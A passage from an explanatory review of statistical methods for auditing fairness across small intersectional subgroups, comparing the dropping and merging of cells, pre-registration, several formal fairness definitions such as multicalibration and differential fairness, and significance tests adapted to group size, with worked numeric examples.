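| Name a few cells in advance | Does a particular suspected disparity exist? |

If the auditor keeps every cell separate and publishes the number of applicants and the number selected in each, other people can add next year's applicants, or another employer's, until a cell is large enough to support a conclusion. They cannot do this if the auditor merges cells and publishes only the combined totals, because those totals cannot be split afterwards.

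Dropping small cells from an audit can make the system look fairer. Himmelreich and colleagues hold that a fairness measure should never improve just because someone dropped data on a group. The largest gap between cells fails this requirement, since removing a cell can shrink the gap but never widen it. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) computes disparity over "retained groups", which at least makes explicit that the result depends on which groups are kept. It also notes that two audits can report the same figure for the worst-off group even when that group is a different cell in each, so a report should name the cell as well as the figure.

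A minimum size also tends to remove intersectional subgroups first. New York City's rule for hiring tools lets auditors exclude categories that make up less than 2% of the data. Native Americans are about 2.9% of the US population, so in a representative national sample they would meet that minimum, but Native American women counted separately would not.

Researchers routinely drop or merge small groups. Simson and colleagues looked at 69 publications that used data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US courts. The data contain six racial categories. Of the 59 that explained their treatment of race well enough to reconstruct it, 38 dropped some groups, 20 merged some, and one kept all six. Only two groups remained in 53 of the 59. Few gave a reason, but Simson and colleagues suspect that many methods are simply more convenient with two groups.

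This evidence comes from research papers, and working auditors may behave differently. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), writing from the auditing firm Eticas, collected audits under New York's law and list demographic inclusiveness among the main difficulties. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) reports that legal requirements and organisational habit often determine the fairness measure, and that assessors commonly apply one measure to several protected attributes. This practice differs from Wang's advice to justify each attribute by its context.

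Merging cells is less drastic than dropping them, because everyone still counts, but it can hide just as much. Suppose two cells have 40 people each, with selection rates of 30% and 70%, and a 95% margin of about 14 points around each rate. Merging them gives one group of 80 people with a rate of 50% and a margin of about 11 points. The estimate is more precise but no longer shows the disparity, and if the company also selects half of everyone else, the merged group's rate matches theirs. The original cells were large enough to reveal the gap, which is 3.9 standard errors and significant even with a Bonferroni correction for 30 tests.

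Merging does help when the cells are alike. Suppose both have a rate of 30%, and the rate for everyone else is 50%. Each cell is then 2.8 standard errors below the rest, short of the 3.14 that the correction requires. Together they are 3.9 standard errors below, so the auditor detects a disparity that testing each cell separately would miss. The auditor cannot tell from the merged figures which of these situations applies, so merging is justified only if there is some other reason to think that the company treats the two groups alike.

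An "other" category seldom comes with such a reason, since its members usually have nothing in common beyond being few. As an exception, Wang and colleagues cite research showing that 97% of people who ticked "Other" for race in the 2000 US census also ticked "Hispanic", so the category was a real social group with an uninformative name. When training models, they tried keeping this category separate, reassigning each person in it to the racial group of the most similar individual, and ignoring it. Keeping it separate often gave the most accurate predictions of employment for its members, but no approach was consistently best for predicting income.

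Merging along a hierarchy is easier to defend, because the groups share something that may affect how a system treats them. But an intersectional subgroup belongs to several larger groups. An auditor with too few Black women over 50 could merge them into Black women, Black people over 50, or women over 50. If the employer is biased against older women, only the last merger avoids diluting the disparity. An auditor who chooses after seeing the results can also pick whichever merger gives the most welcome answer.

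Wang and colleagues tested how much related groups resemble one another. They trained each model on the same number of people, all of one race and sex, and checked how well it ranked Black women by their likely outcome, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For income, the choice of training group made little difference. For commuting time, the model trained on Black women scored 67, compared with 64 for the one trained on Black men, 63 for white women and 59 for white men, with margins of error of one or two points. Merging Black women with white men would therefore be the hardest to justify when predicting commuting time. The test is only a rough guide for auditors, though, because two groups can follow the same predictive patterns and still have very different selection rates.

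### Naming cells before seeing the data

An auditor can test fewer cells instead of enlarging them. If history or a pattern of complaints points to three of the 30 cells, and the auditor names those three before looking at any results, the Bonferroni correction covers three tests instead of 30. With 385 people in each group, the power to detect a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40% rises from 37% to about 66%. For a cell of 40 people compared with a much larger one, the minimum detectable effect falls from about 30 percentage points to 25, which is still very large because the cell still has only 40 people.

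Data from a US survey of medical spending show the same effect. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) trained a model to predict patients' use of health care and compared its results across 134 binary attributes. The true positive rates of two racial groups differed by 12.1 percentage points. If race had been the only attribute tested, the 95% interval would have run from 0.3 to 23.8 points, which excludes zero. Correcting for all 134 attributes widened the interval to between −9.3 and 33.4 points, so the difference was no longer significant.

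This makes it valuable to list the attributes honestly in advance, but it also tempts people to manipulate the list. Meding and Hagendorff use "fairness hacking" for the practice of adding or removing attributes, or switching measures, until the desired result appears. They simulated 100 people with 1,000 random attributes and no bias. Some attributes showed large gaps by chance and others showed none, so a person could have used the same data to argue for or against discrimination. The same can happen with only 30 cells. If an auditor tests all 30, reports the three largest gaps, and corrects for only three tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% instead of 5%. A company that wants a clean result can instead pad the list with attributes that nobody suspects, until the correction is so strict that the gap that matters is no longer statistically significant.

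A list written before the analysis prevents both tricks, provided that it gives reasons and is specific. It should name the exact subgroups, not just the attributes to combine. Roy and colleagues fixed three intersections in advance for their clinical audit, but a single intersection, such as race and sex, contains a subgroup for every pair of values. The list should also name the comparison group. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing pairs, such as working-class women and working-class men, for a substantive reason instead of comparing whichever groups turn out highest and lowest. Choosing pairs this way also avoids the upward bias of the largest gap.

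A list of subgroups chosen in advance misses any harm that nobody suspected. Gasdaglis and Madva describe an experiment in which people recommended starting salaries for applicants for a job as assistant manager of a shop. The applications differed only in signals of race and sexuality. Participants recommended a higher salary for the straight white man than for the straight Black man or the gay white man, but no higher than for the gay Black man. An auditor who assumed that two disadvantages must be worse than one would have listed only gay Black men, found no gap, and missed the two groups that were offered less.

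Auditors can limit this risk by also publishing counts and intervals for the cells they did not name, and by labelling those results exploratory, as Meding and Hagendorff advise. If one of those cells shows a surprising gap, the auditor can add it to next year's list and test it on new applicants, correcting only for the few cells on that list. The same precaution applies when software searches for the worst-treated subgroup, because it may compare thousands of groups before reporting one.

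## Formal definitions of fairness across many subgroups

Software that searches for the worst-treated subgroup needs a rule for ranking groups. For example, it might have to compare ten people whose selection rate is 40 percentage points below average with 2,000 people whose rate is 5 points below. Researchers have proposed several formal definitions of fairness that settle such comparisons. Each sets a limit for thousands of subgroups at once, and they differ most in how they treat small groups.

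The employer whose disparity barely showed in the totals is a useful test case. It selected 20 of 100 Black women and half of the other 2,100 applicants, so its overall selection rate was 48.6%.

### Weighting a disparity by the group's share

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, use the term "fairness gerrymandering" for a system that looks fair on each protected attribute but treats some combinations badly, whether by design or by accident. To rule this out, they start from a collection of groups, which can include broad ones such as all women as well as single cells. For every group g in the collection, they require

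P(g) × | P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | g) | ≤ γ

The first factor is the group's share of the population, and the second is the distance between its selection rate and the overall rate. The auditor chooses the limit, γ. A parallel version for false positive rates counts only people who do not merit the favourable decision.

Black women are 4.5% of the employer's applicants, and their selection rate is 28.6 points below the overall rate, so their weighted disparity is 0.013. The employer fails if γ is 0.01 and passes if γ is 0.02. At the overall rate, the employer would have selected about 49 Black women instead of 20, a difference equal to 1.3% of all applicants. The definition therefore limits the share of all decisions that a disparity affects, not the size of the disparity within the group. A group whose share of applicants is smaller than γ can never cause the employer to fail.

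Kearns and colleagues accept this exemption for statistical reasons. In the company with 10,000 applicants, the smallest cell had 40 people and a margin of 15.5 points around its selection rate. Multiplying that margin by the cell's share of applicants, 0.004, gives a margin of about 0.0006 around its weighted disparity. The weighted figure is in effect an average over all 10,000 records, most of which contribute almost nothing, so its precision depends on the size of the whole dataset.

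That also makes it possible to check very many groups with one sample. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, an average of m independent values between 0 and 1 misses its expected value by more than t with a probability of at most 2e^(−2t²m). For K groups, the chance that any of the K averages misses by that much is at most K times larger. If the auditor wants this chance to be no more than 5%, solving for m gives

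m = ln(2K / 0.05) / (2t²)

The table applies the formula to the share of all records that belong to selected members of each group, with t = 0.01. The auditor can estimate the groups' shares and the overall selection rate in the same way. The figures are worst-case guarantees, and a smaller sample is often enough.

| Number of groups | Records that guarantee an error of at most 0.01 for all of them |
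|---|---|
| 30 | 35,000 |
| 2,592 | 58,000 |
| About 1 billion (30 yes-or-no attributes) | 122,000 |

Going from 30 groups to a billion takes only three and a half times as many records, because m grows with the logarithm of K. Kearns and colleagues prove a similar bound for infinite collections of groups. Their bound replaces the logarithm with the collection's VC dimension, the largest number of people that its groups can split in every possible way. The collection still needs some structure, because if it contained every possible set of people, one set would be everyone the system misjudged, and no imperfect system could pass.

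The guarantee is weak for small groups. To convert an error in the weighted disparity into an error in the selection rate, the auditor divides by the group's share. For the cell of 40, an error of 0.01 becomes 0.01/0.004, or 250 percentage points, which excludes no possible selection rate. Weighting gives the auditor a different quantity that can be estimated from the data, but it adds no information about the 40 people.

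### Why finding the worst group is hard

An auditor with a large enough sample must still find the subgroup with the worst fairness violation. A computer can check 30 subgroups one by one, but 30 attributes produce too many combinations to check this way. Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly, no efficient method can find the worst subgroup in every dataset.

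Their proof links auditing to prediction. Suppose a system selects half of all applicants, but 80% of a group that makes up a tenth of them. The group's weighted disparity is 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03. Someone who guesses "selected" for every member of the group and "rejected" for everyone else will be right 56% of the time. When the system selects half of all applicants, the accuracy of this guess is always 50% plus twice the weighted disparity. If the group's selection rate is below average, the guesser reverses the guesses. The group with the largest weighted disparity is therefore the one whose membership best predicts the system's decisions.

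Computer scientists call this prediction task weak agnostic learning. The goal is to find a rule that does somewhat better than guessing whenever one exists, even if no rule fits the data perfectly. This is hard in the worst case, even for rules as simple as "female and Black and over 50".

The link also helps in practice, because ordinary prediction methods often work well on real data despite such results. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for groups defined by 18 mostly race-related attributes in data on 1,994 US communities. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) likewise describes auditing as hard in the worst case but workable with standard methods. It adds that common techniques for making classifiers fair often satisfy the limits for single attributes but leave substantial violations for intersectional subgroups. If a search finds a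 group, the auditor can calculate its disparity directly, but if it finds none, a badly treated group may still exist.

### Multicalibration

Some systems produce a probability instead of a yes or no, such as the chance that a borrower will repay. These predictions are calibrated if, among people with a score of 70%, about 70% do repay. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, extend this requirement to many overlapping groups. A system is multicalibrated if, for every group S in a chosen collection and every score v,

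| v − average true probability among members of S with score v | ≤ α

Suppose a lender gives each of 200 people in a neighbourhood a 50% chance of repaying, and 100 of them repay. The scores are calibrated for the neighbourhood. But if the 100 who repaid were exactly the residents with steady jobs, the scores were 50 percentage points too low for them and 50 too high for everyone else. The scores would fail multicalibration as long as the collection of groups included residents with steady jobs. The groups need not involve protected attributes.

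Unlike the definition of Kearns and colleagues, multicalibration does not require equal rates across groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But if 50% is the cut-off for predicting rain, the false positive rate is 100% in the first city, where both dry days had a rainy forecast, and zero in the second. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues do not consider this unfair, because nobody could have told the dry days from the wet ones in advance. They make the same point about Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease much more common among Ashkenazi Jews, where equalising error rates would mean distorting accurate predictions.

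This makes multicalibration a good fit for medical risk scores, but a weaker safeguard when the outcome data are unfair. If managers underrated Black women in the past, a system that accurately predicts managers' ratings will be multicalibrated and will continue to underrate Black women. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not address unfair data.

Small numbers limit the guarantee in two ways. First, it covers only groups above a minimum share of the population. The upper bound on the number of records the training algorithm needs grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and with 1/(minimum share)^1.5, so lowering the minimum from 10% to 1% multiplies the bound by about 32. Second, the definition leaves out up to a fraction α of each group, because some scores go to too few people to check. For the rest of the group, the tolerance applies to the average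 error at each score. If it applied to the total error at each score as a share of the whole population, a system could spread a group's members over many slightly different scores so that no single error exceeded the tolerance.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proved that learning a multicalibrated predictor is as hard as weak agnostic learning, so this definition has the same computational problem as share-weighting.

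### Differential fairness

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, start from the four-fifths rule and remove the population share altogether. A system is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome y and every pair of cells i and j,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | i) / P(Ŷ = y | j) ≤ e^ε

If ε is 0, every cell has the same rates. The four-fifths rule corresponds to an ε of 0.223, because e^(−0.223) is 0.8. For the employer with 2,200 applicants, the most extreme ratio is 50% to 20%, or 2.5, so ε is ln(2.5), or 0.92. Because ε is calculated from rates alone, it would still be 0.92 if the employer had considered ten Black women and selected two.

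The limit covers every outcome, including rejection. An employer that selects 98% of one cell and 95% of another has an impact ratio of 0.97, but it rejects the second cell 2.5 times as often, so its ε is also 0.92. Giving both employers' rates the same ε seems reasonable in a setting where rejection means losing custody of a child, but much less so for a job that nearly every applicant gets.

*Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) defines versions that compare only the favourable outcome, which would give the second employer an ε of 0.03. It also extends the idea to true and false positive rates, and to outcomes already present in a dataset. In the Adult census data, 30% of white men and 6% of Black women had high incomes, a ratio of 5, so the dataset itself has an ε of at least 1.61.

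A limit on the full intersections automatically applies to single attributes. Foulds and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical university admissions example, adapted from a medical one.

| Admitted | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) | 315 of 357 (88%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 247 of 343 (72%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) | |

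The university admits gender A at a higher rate within each race but gender B at a higher rate overall, because most applicants of gender B belong to the race with the higher admission rate. Even with this reversal, ε is largest for the four combinations of race and gender, at 1.51, compared with 0.87 for race alone and 0.23 for gender alone.

A larger group's rate is an average of its cells' rates, weighted by their sizes, so it cannot be higher than the highest of these rates or lower than the lowest. The ratio between two larger groups' rates therefore cannot exceed the ratio between the highest and lowest cell rates. Morina and colleagues prove the same result for their definitions. With ten yes-or-no attributes, an auditor needs to check only 1,024 cells to cover all 59,048 groups that combinations of the attributes can define.

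Share-weighting lacks this property because shortfalls add up. If women are divided into two cells that each have a shortfall equal to 1% of the population, women as a whole have a shortfall of 2%, so the auditor has to check the larger group separately.

Treating every cell alike makes ε depend on the cells with the least data. Foulds and colleagues prove a sampling guarantee for their definition, but its precision depends on the number of records in each cell, not in the whole dataset. If an employer selects nobody from a cell of five, the ratio involves division by zero and ε is infinite. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem by estimating ε with Bayesian models.

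A simple remedy is to add a small number of imaginary selections and rejections to every cell. Adding one of each makes the rate for the cell of five 1/7, or 14%, and ε is 1.25 when that cell is compared with a large cell at 50%. Adding a tenth of each makes the rate 2% and ε 3.26. The auditor's choice of smoothing therefore affects ε more than the data do in this case. Even when no count is zero, ε is biased upward, like any measure based on extremes. For the ten cells of 25 people with identical true rates, it would typically be about 0.6 instead of 0.

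### Allowing a few severe disparities

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, use the same ratios but let a limited proportion of comparisons exceed the limit. Pick a decision at random, then pick two people at random who received it. Let U be the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio between their cells' rates for that decision. A system is (ε, δ)-probably intersectionally fair if

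P(U > ε) ≤ δ

When δ is 0, every pair of cells must meet the limit, as in differential fairness. Molina and Loiseau argue that guaranteeing fairness for every cell may be pointless when there are very many cells. A company may rarely deal with some groups, and if a system mistreats one person in a thousand, it may be possible to compensate that person directly.

For the employer with 2,200 applicants, U exceeds the four-fifths limit of 0.223 whenever exactly one of the two people is a Black woman, which happens in about 8.5% of comparisons. Molina and Loiseau set δ at 0.1 in their experiments. The employer passes by that standard, even though it selects Black women at 40% of the rate for everyone else.

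Molina and Loiseau mainly aim to estimate intersectional unfairness from single-attribute data, which are far more plentiful. They assume that the attributes are independent of one another, both among all applicants and among those who received the same decision. They prove that the largest log ratio between cells then equals the sum of the largest log ratios for each attribute (taking whichever decision gives the larger sum). Adding logarithms means multiplying ratios, so impact ratios of 0.90 by sex and 0.85 by race would suggest about 0.77 for the worst cell, which would fail the four-fifths rule even though both attributes pass it.

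For a yes-or-no decision, the two conditions can both hold exactly only if at most one attribute affects the selection rate. Suppose the overall selection rate is 50%, with 60% for men and for race A, and 40% for women and for race B. Multiplying the effects gives men of race A a selection rate of 50% × 1.2 × 1.2, or 72%, and a rejection rate of 50% × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32%. These two rates add up to 104%, which is impossible. When the disparities are mild, the contradiction is small, so the sum can still be a useful approximation.

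It can also fail completely. In the example where selection rates of 70% and 30% cancelled exactly in the totals, the sum is zero, but the true log ratio between the cells is 0.85. Race and sex were independent among the applicants but not among those selected, who were mostly men of race A or women of race B.

Molina and Loiseau therefore add a term for dependence. They prove that any system is (ε, δ)-probably fair with

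ε = (sum of the single-attribute log ratios) + 2√2 × s / √δ

where s is zero if both independence conditions hold and grows as the attributes become more entangled. The auditor can estimate s with a precision that depends on the total number of records. In the cancelling example, s is 0.39, and with δ = 0.1 the bound is 3.5. That guarantees only that in at least 90% of comparisons neither rate is more than about 32 times the other, when the true maximum is 2.3. The bound holds, but it is far too loose to clear anyone.

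Their experiments show the same pattern. They trained a model to predict poverty from US census records of 2.5 million people and analysed 12 sets of eight attributes, using samples of at most 2,000 records. The bounds were loose, but the simple sum was reasonably close to the true figure on average, and its error shrank much faster than that of smoothed cell estimates. The sum became more accurate still when they merged strongly related attributes into one wherever the data allowed. An auditor could use the sum to decide where to collect more data, but treating a low sum as evidence of fairness would be risky, because the sum is lowest when disparities cancel out.

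### Three demands on a definition

Himmelreich and colleagues propose three demands that a measure of intersectional fairness should meet:

- **Minimal justice:** the standard should be no lower for some groups than for others, particularly groups that have faced discrimination.
- **Consistent conceptualization:** the measure should apply one idea of fairness throughout.
- **Incentive compatibility:** nobody should be able to improve the result by avoiding data collection or by making predictions they know to be wrong.

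Weighting each group's disparity by its share of the population violates minimal justice. A group one-tenth the size of another can have ten times the disparity before it breaches the limit. With γ at 0.01, a group below 1% of the population has no protection. Such a group could contain almost 100,000 people in a benefits system with ten million claimants. Foulds and colleagues had already raised this objection, and they found that weighted disparities in the Adult data tended to rise with group size, so a small minority will seldom determine the result.

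Probable fairness also mainly exempts small groups, because a random comparison seldom includes their members. For the 2,200 applicants, it exempts only Black women. Multicalibration applies the same tolerance to every group above the minimum share and does not protect smaller groups. Only differential fairness applies the same limit to cells of all sizes.

Himmelreich and colleagues consider differential fairness consistent because it requires near-equality without exceptions. They fault probable fairness for requiring equality while permitting severe inequality for a few. Molina and Loiseau at least make the exception explicit, and a reader who objects to it can ask for a smaller δ. Share-weighting consistently applies a cap on the number of affected decisions to every group, but this is not what most people mean by equal treatment. Multicalibration consistently aims at accuracy, except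 for the people and groups it leaves out.

No definition fully meets the third demand. Differential fairness usually rewards data collection, since more data reduces the upward bias in ε. But an auditor can also lower ε by dropping a cell that raises it, and an employer can lower it by knowingly rejecting able people from the favoured group. Foulds and colleagues would dispute the second complaint, because they argue that differences in measured merit often result from unfair social conditions, so accurate prediction should not be the main goal. Morina and colleagues' version for true positive rates avoids the second problem, because perfect predictions give every cell a true positive rate of 100%. Multicalibration comes closest to meeting the demand, since the true probabilities always satisfy it.

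Himmelreich and colleagues argue against share-weighting by imagining a model with an accuracy of 85% overall and 15% for one group, a gap of 0.7. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted disparity is 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.007. If the auditor collects more records from the group until it makes up 20%, the weighted disparity rises to 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14 (misprinted in the paper as 0.014). With a limit of 0.05, the model passes before the extra data collection and fails afterwards, although the model itself has not changed.

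The example needs a small correction, because the extra records would also lower the overall accuracy. If accuracy for everyone else stays at about 86%, overall accuracy drops to 72% and the weighted disparity is 0.11, which is 16 times the original figure, so the objection still holds. Probable fairness has the same weakness. If the employer's auditor doubled the number of Black women in the data, with the same selection rate, the share of comparisons over the limit would rise from 8.5% to about 15%, and the employer would fail.

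Himmelreich and colleagues also tested share-weighting on benchmark datasets, retraining the models as they added data. When they added records only from small groups, the weighted disparity rose for every small group in the Adult data and in a bank's marketing data, and at least initially for nearly all of them in two other datasets. The weighted disparity stayed level or tended to fall when they enlarged the whole dataset evenly.

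### The reply for share-weighting

Defenders of share-weighting can answer the objection about incentives by pointing out that Kearns and colleagues define P(g) as the group's share of the population, not of the audit data. Their theorems assume a random sample, in which the two shares agree. Collecting extra records from one group makes the sample non-random, so the auditor should take the group's share from another source, such as a census or the full list of applicants. In the example, the share then stays at 1% and the weighted disparity at 0.007 however many records the auditor adds. The extra records only make the estimate of the group's accuracy more precise. The benchmark results are consistent with this reply, because the perverse effect appeared only when the group's share of the data changed.

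The reply does not help with minimal justice. With the correct population share, the model in the example always passes, even though it is wrong about 85% of the group's members. Defenders could say that preventing the largest number of unfair decisions matters most. Foulds and colleagues recognise this utilitarian argument but do not accept it. Defenders could also choose a smaller γ, which would have to be below 0.002 to catch a 20-point gap in a group that makes up 1% of the population. But the auditor would still need around 40 members of the group to detect a gap of that size with 80% power, even without a correction for multiple testing, so small cells would again be a problem.

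Share-weighting is therefore better for finding the disparities that affect the most people than for ruling out unfairness to small groups. An auditor who uses it should at least list every group whose share is below γ, because those groups would have passed however the system treated them.

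## Significance tests that adapt to group size

Share-weighting handles small groups by lowering the standard that applies to them. With a significance test, an auditor can instead apply the same standard to every group and base the verdict on the strength of the evidence. However, the usual test relies on a large-sample approximation, so an auditor who uses it on very small groups will raise false alarms about them.

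### Switching methods when counts are low

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* proposes a procedure with one test for well-filled cells and another for sparse ones. It compares a subgroup's selection rate with that of everyone else:

1. Count the people selected and rejected inside the subgroup, and the people selected and rejected outside it.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, calculate the gap between the two rates and a 95% confidence interval of 1.96 standard errors either way.
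3. If any count is below 30, calculate a Bayesian credible interval for the gap instead.
4. Report a disparity if the interval excludes zero.

The choice of test depends on the number of decisions of each kind as well as the number of people. If a company selects 12 of the 1,000 applicants in a cell, the auditor still uses the Bayesian test.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes which rates are plausible before anyone sees the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior distribution, and a 95% credible interval covers the middle 95% of the posterior. The procedure uses a Dirichlet-multinomial model, in which each person falls into one of the four categories in step 1 and a Dirichlet distribution describes the uncertainty about the probabilities of those categories. The default prior is flat, which has the same effect as adding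 one imaginary person to each category.

Suppose a company selects two of the ten applicants in one cell and half of its thousands of other applicants. Adding one imaginary selection and one imaginary rejection gives the cell three selections and nine rejections. The posterior for its selection rate is then a Beta(3, 9) distribution, with a mean of 25% and a 95% interval from 6.0% to 51.8%. The rate for the other applicants is known almost exactly, so subtracting 50% gives an interval for the gap of about −44 to +2 percentage points. Because this interval includes zero, the auditor reports no disparity.

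This result can be checked by hand. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that this cell's true rate exceeds 50% equals the chance of at most two heads in 11 tosses of a fair coin, one more toss than there are people in the cell. That chance is (1 + 11 + 55)/2,048, or 3.3%. The interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so 50% falls just inside it and the result just misses significance. If the company had selected one person instead of two, the probability would have been 12/2,048, or 0.6%, and the auditor would have reported a disparity.

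For the same ten people, the large-sample formula instead gives an interval for the selection rate of −5% to 45%, which includes impossible values and excludes 50%. The problem is worse in the Adult census data, where one test set contained two girls under 18 in the racial category "Other". The large-sample and bootstrap intervals for their gap both ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for a group of two. The Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to 48.8 points. For the 1,522 Black people in the data, the large-sample and Bayesian intervals were nearly identical.

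The researchers also varied the count at which the procedure switches methods. Across all groups and repetitions in the Adult data, it reported 1,159 disparities with the switch at 1 and 1,097 with the switch at 30. The total barely changed among settings of 10 or more, so 30 is a fairly safe choice.

The flat prior is less safe, because it is centred on a rate of 50%. If the company selects only 10% of applicants and a cell's only member happens to be selected, the credible interval for the cell's rate starts at about 16%, so the auditor would report that the company favours this group. With equal treatment, that would happen in 10% of one-member cells. An auditor can base the prior on past data instead, but the result in tiny cells then depends largely on the choice of prior. For the two girls, priors based on the training data gave intervals whose upper ends ranged from 0 to 3.7 points,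 compared with 48.8 points for the flat prior. The procedure also tests each group at the 5% level without correcting for the number of groups, so the auditor has to add a correction.

### How small is too small

If a cell is too small for even the most extreme outcome to be significant, it falls below what the paper calls the resolution limit. The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), calls this range the "no-power zone".

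With the flat prior, the limit follows from a short formula. If the company rejects all n members of a cell and selects a share s of everyone else, the result is significant only if

(1 − s)^(n + 1) ≤ 0.025

When the company rejects 90% of other applicants, s is 0.1 and n must be at least 35. The other rows come from the same formula.

| Selection rate for everyone else | Smallest cell that can show a disadvantage, if the company rejects all its members |
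|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 10 |
| 20% | 16 |
| 10% | 35 |
| 5% | 71 |
| 2% | 182 |

A Bonferroni correction for 30 cells would raise the figure from 35 to 67. The limit therefore matters most for jobs with many applicants and few places, where an auditor may have to declare most intersectional subgroups untestable.

Even a cell that reaches the limit is too small for a reliable test. Suppose each applicant in a cell of 35 has a 2% chance of being selected, compared with 10% for other applicants, an impact ratio of 0.2. The company will reject all 35 about half the time. Otherwise it will select at least one, and the test will miss a disparity far worse than the four-fifths rule allows.

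### Comparison with a fixed threshold

The researchers compared their procedure with a rule that flags any gap above 10 percentage points. They used the Adult data and the COMPAS data on reoffending, and divided each at random into a training set and a test set half its size. They trained a model, audited every group defined by race, age, sex or a combination of these, and repeated the process 20 times.

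The fixed threshold and the significance test often agreed, but not for small groups. In one small COMPAS subgroup, the observed gap exceeded 10 points in every repetition, yet the intervals were too wide to rule out equal treatment. In another, the fixed threshold flagged the group in roughly half of the repetitions, while the significance test never did. In a large Adult group, by contrast, the gap stayed below 10 points but was clearly different from zero.

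These results show that the rules disagree, but not which one is right, because nobody knows the true disparity in each group. The test's consistency is also weak evidence in its favour, because a test that can hardly ever reach significance in a small group will give the same answer in nearly every repetition, whether or not the model is fair.

The paper also describes the four-fifths rule as a threshold of 0.2 on the difference between two selection rates. The rule sets a threshold of 0.8 on their ratio, and the two versions agree only when the higher rate is 100%. If an employer selects 10% of men and 2% of women, the difference is 0.08, well below 0.2, but the impact ratio is 0.2, far below 0.8. The mistake does not affect the test, which uses neither threshold, and the same method works for ratios. In the example of ten applicants, dividing the credible interval by 50% gives an impact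 ratio between 0.12 and 1.04.

### The optimist's and pessimist's tests

The size-adaptive procedure presumes fairness, as the optimist's model of Himmelreich and colleagues does and their pessimist's model does not. Both of their tests compare a model's accuracy for each group with a minimum, c:

- **Optimist's test:** the model is unfair if accuracy + 1.64 standard errors is below c for any group.
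- **Pessimist's test:** the model is fair only if accuracy − 1.64 standard errors is above c for every group.

The multiplier is 1.64 instead of 1.96 because each test is one-sided. If a model is correct for 80% of a group's members, the standard error of its accuracy is 8 percentage points for a group of 25 and 0.8 points for a group of 2,500.

| | 25 people | 2,500 people |
|---|---|---|
| Range within 1.64 standard errors | 66.9% to 93.1% | 78.7% to 81.3% |
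| Optimist's test, minimum of 85% | Pass | Fail |
| Pessimist's test, minimum of 85% | Fail | Fail |
| Optimist's test, minimum of 75% | Pass | Pass |
| Pessimist's test, minimum of 75% | Fail | Pass |

The two tests also differ in who bears the burden when little is known about a small group. Under the optimist's test, the group's members bear it, because the model stays in use even if it serves them badly. Under the pessimist's test, the burden falls first on the model's owner, who has to collect data on about 173 people before an observed accuracy of 80% is enough to show that the model meets the 75% minimum. It can also fall on people the model would have helped. If a hospital cannot use a good model for assigning extra care because one group is too small to test, patients in every group may get worse care. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest that the pessimist's test may suit uses with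 greater ethical risks.

Testing many groups calls for a multiple-testing correction if each test assumes the model is fair until the data show otherwise. If each test instead assumes the model fails the group, the overall verdict needs no correction. A model that does fail one group can pass the audit only by passing that group's test, which has at most a 5% chance in large samples. But even a good model will find it difficult to pass every test. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of 30 independent tests, it will pass all 30 in only about one of 800 audits.

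Both tests also require each group to meet a minimum instead of requiring equality between groups. A model that is 99% accurate for men and 81% accurate for women can pass a minimum of 80% if the groups are large enough. Himmelreich and colleagues defend this on ethical grounds, arguing that fairness means everyone gets enough, not that everyone gets the same. An auditor checking for discrimination will usually want to compare groups as well.

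The pessimist's test has another flaw, because the standard-error formula gives zero whenever the model is right about everyone in a group. A group with one member and one correct prediction therefore passes any minimum below 100%. A flat Bayesian prior would put the lower bound at 22%, which much better reflects the evidence from one correct prediction.

### Incentives to collect data

The optimist's test seems to give a company that expects poor results a reason not to collect more data. Suppose a model's observed accuracy for a group is 70% and the minimum is 80%. With 25 people, the upper bound is 85% and the model passes, but with 100 people and the same observed accuracy, the upper bound is 77.5% and it fails.

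Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect in 18 benchmark datasets. They identified the group that determined each test's result, trained models with 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of that group's records, and recalculated the highest minimum each model could pass. They also repeated the experiment with growing samples of the whole dataset. When they added records from the critical group alone, results tended to improve under both tests, so more data did not usually hurt the model's rating, even under the optimist's test.

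This probably happened because the extra records made the models better. That matters to a developer who can retrain a model, but much less to a company that has bought a finished one. Extra audit records cannot improve a finished model, so the original worry remains. The researchers also measured accuracy partly on the models' training records, which can make a model look more accurate than it would be on new people.

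### Bounds that hold for every group at once

An auditor who tests groups separately has to correct for multiple testing afterwards. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès build the correction into the margins of error, using the bootstrap. They draw a new sample from the audit records, calculate how far each group's disparity has moved from its original value, and divide each movement by a scale that depends on the group's size. They keep only the largest scaled movement. After many repetitions (500 in their simulations), they find the value t that 95% of these maxima do not exceed. The lower bound for each group is

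observed disparity − t × the group's scale

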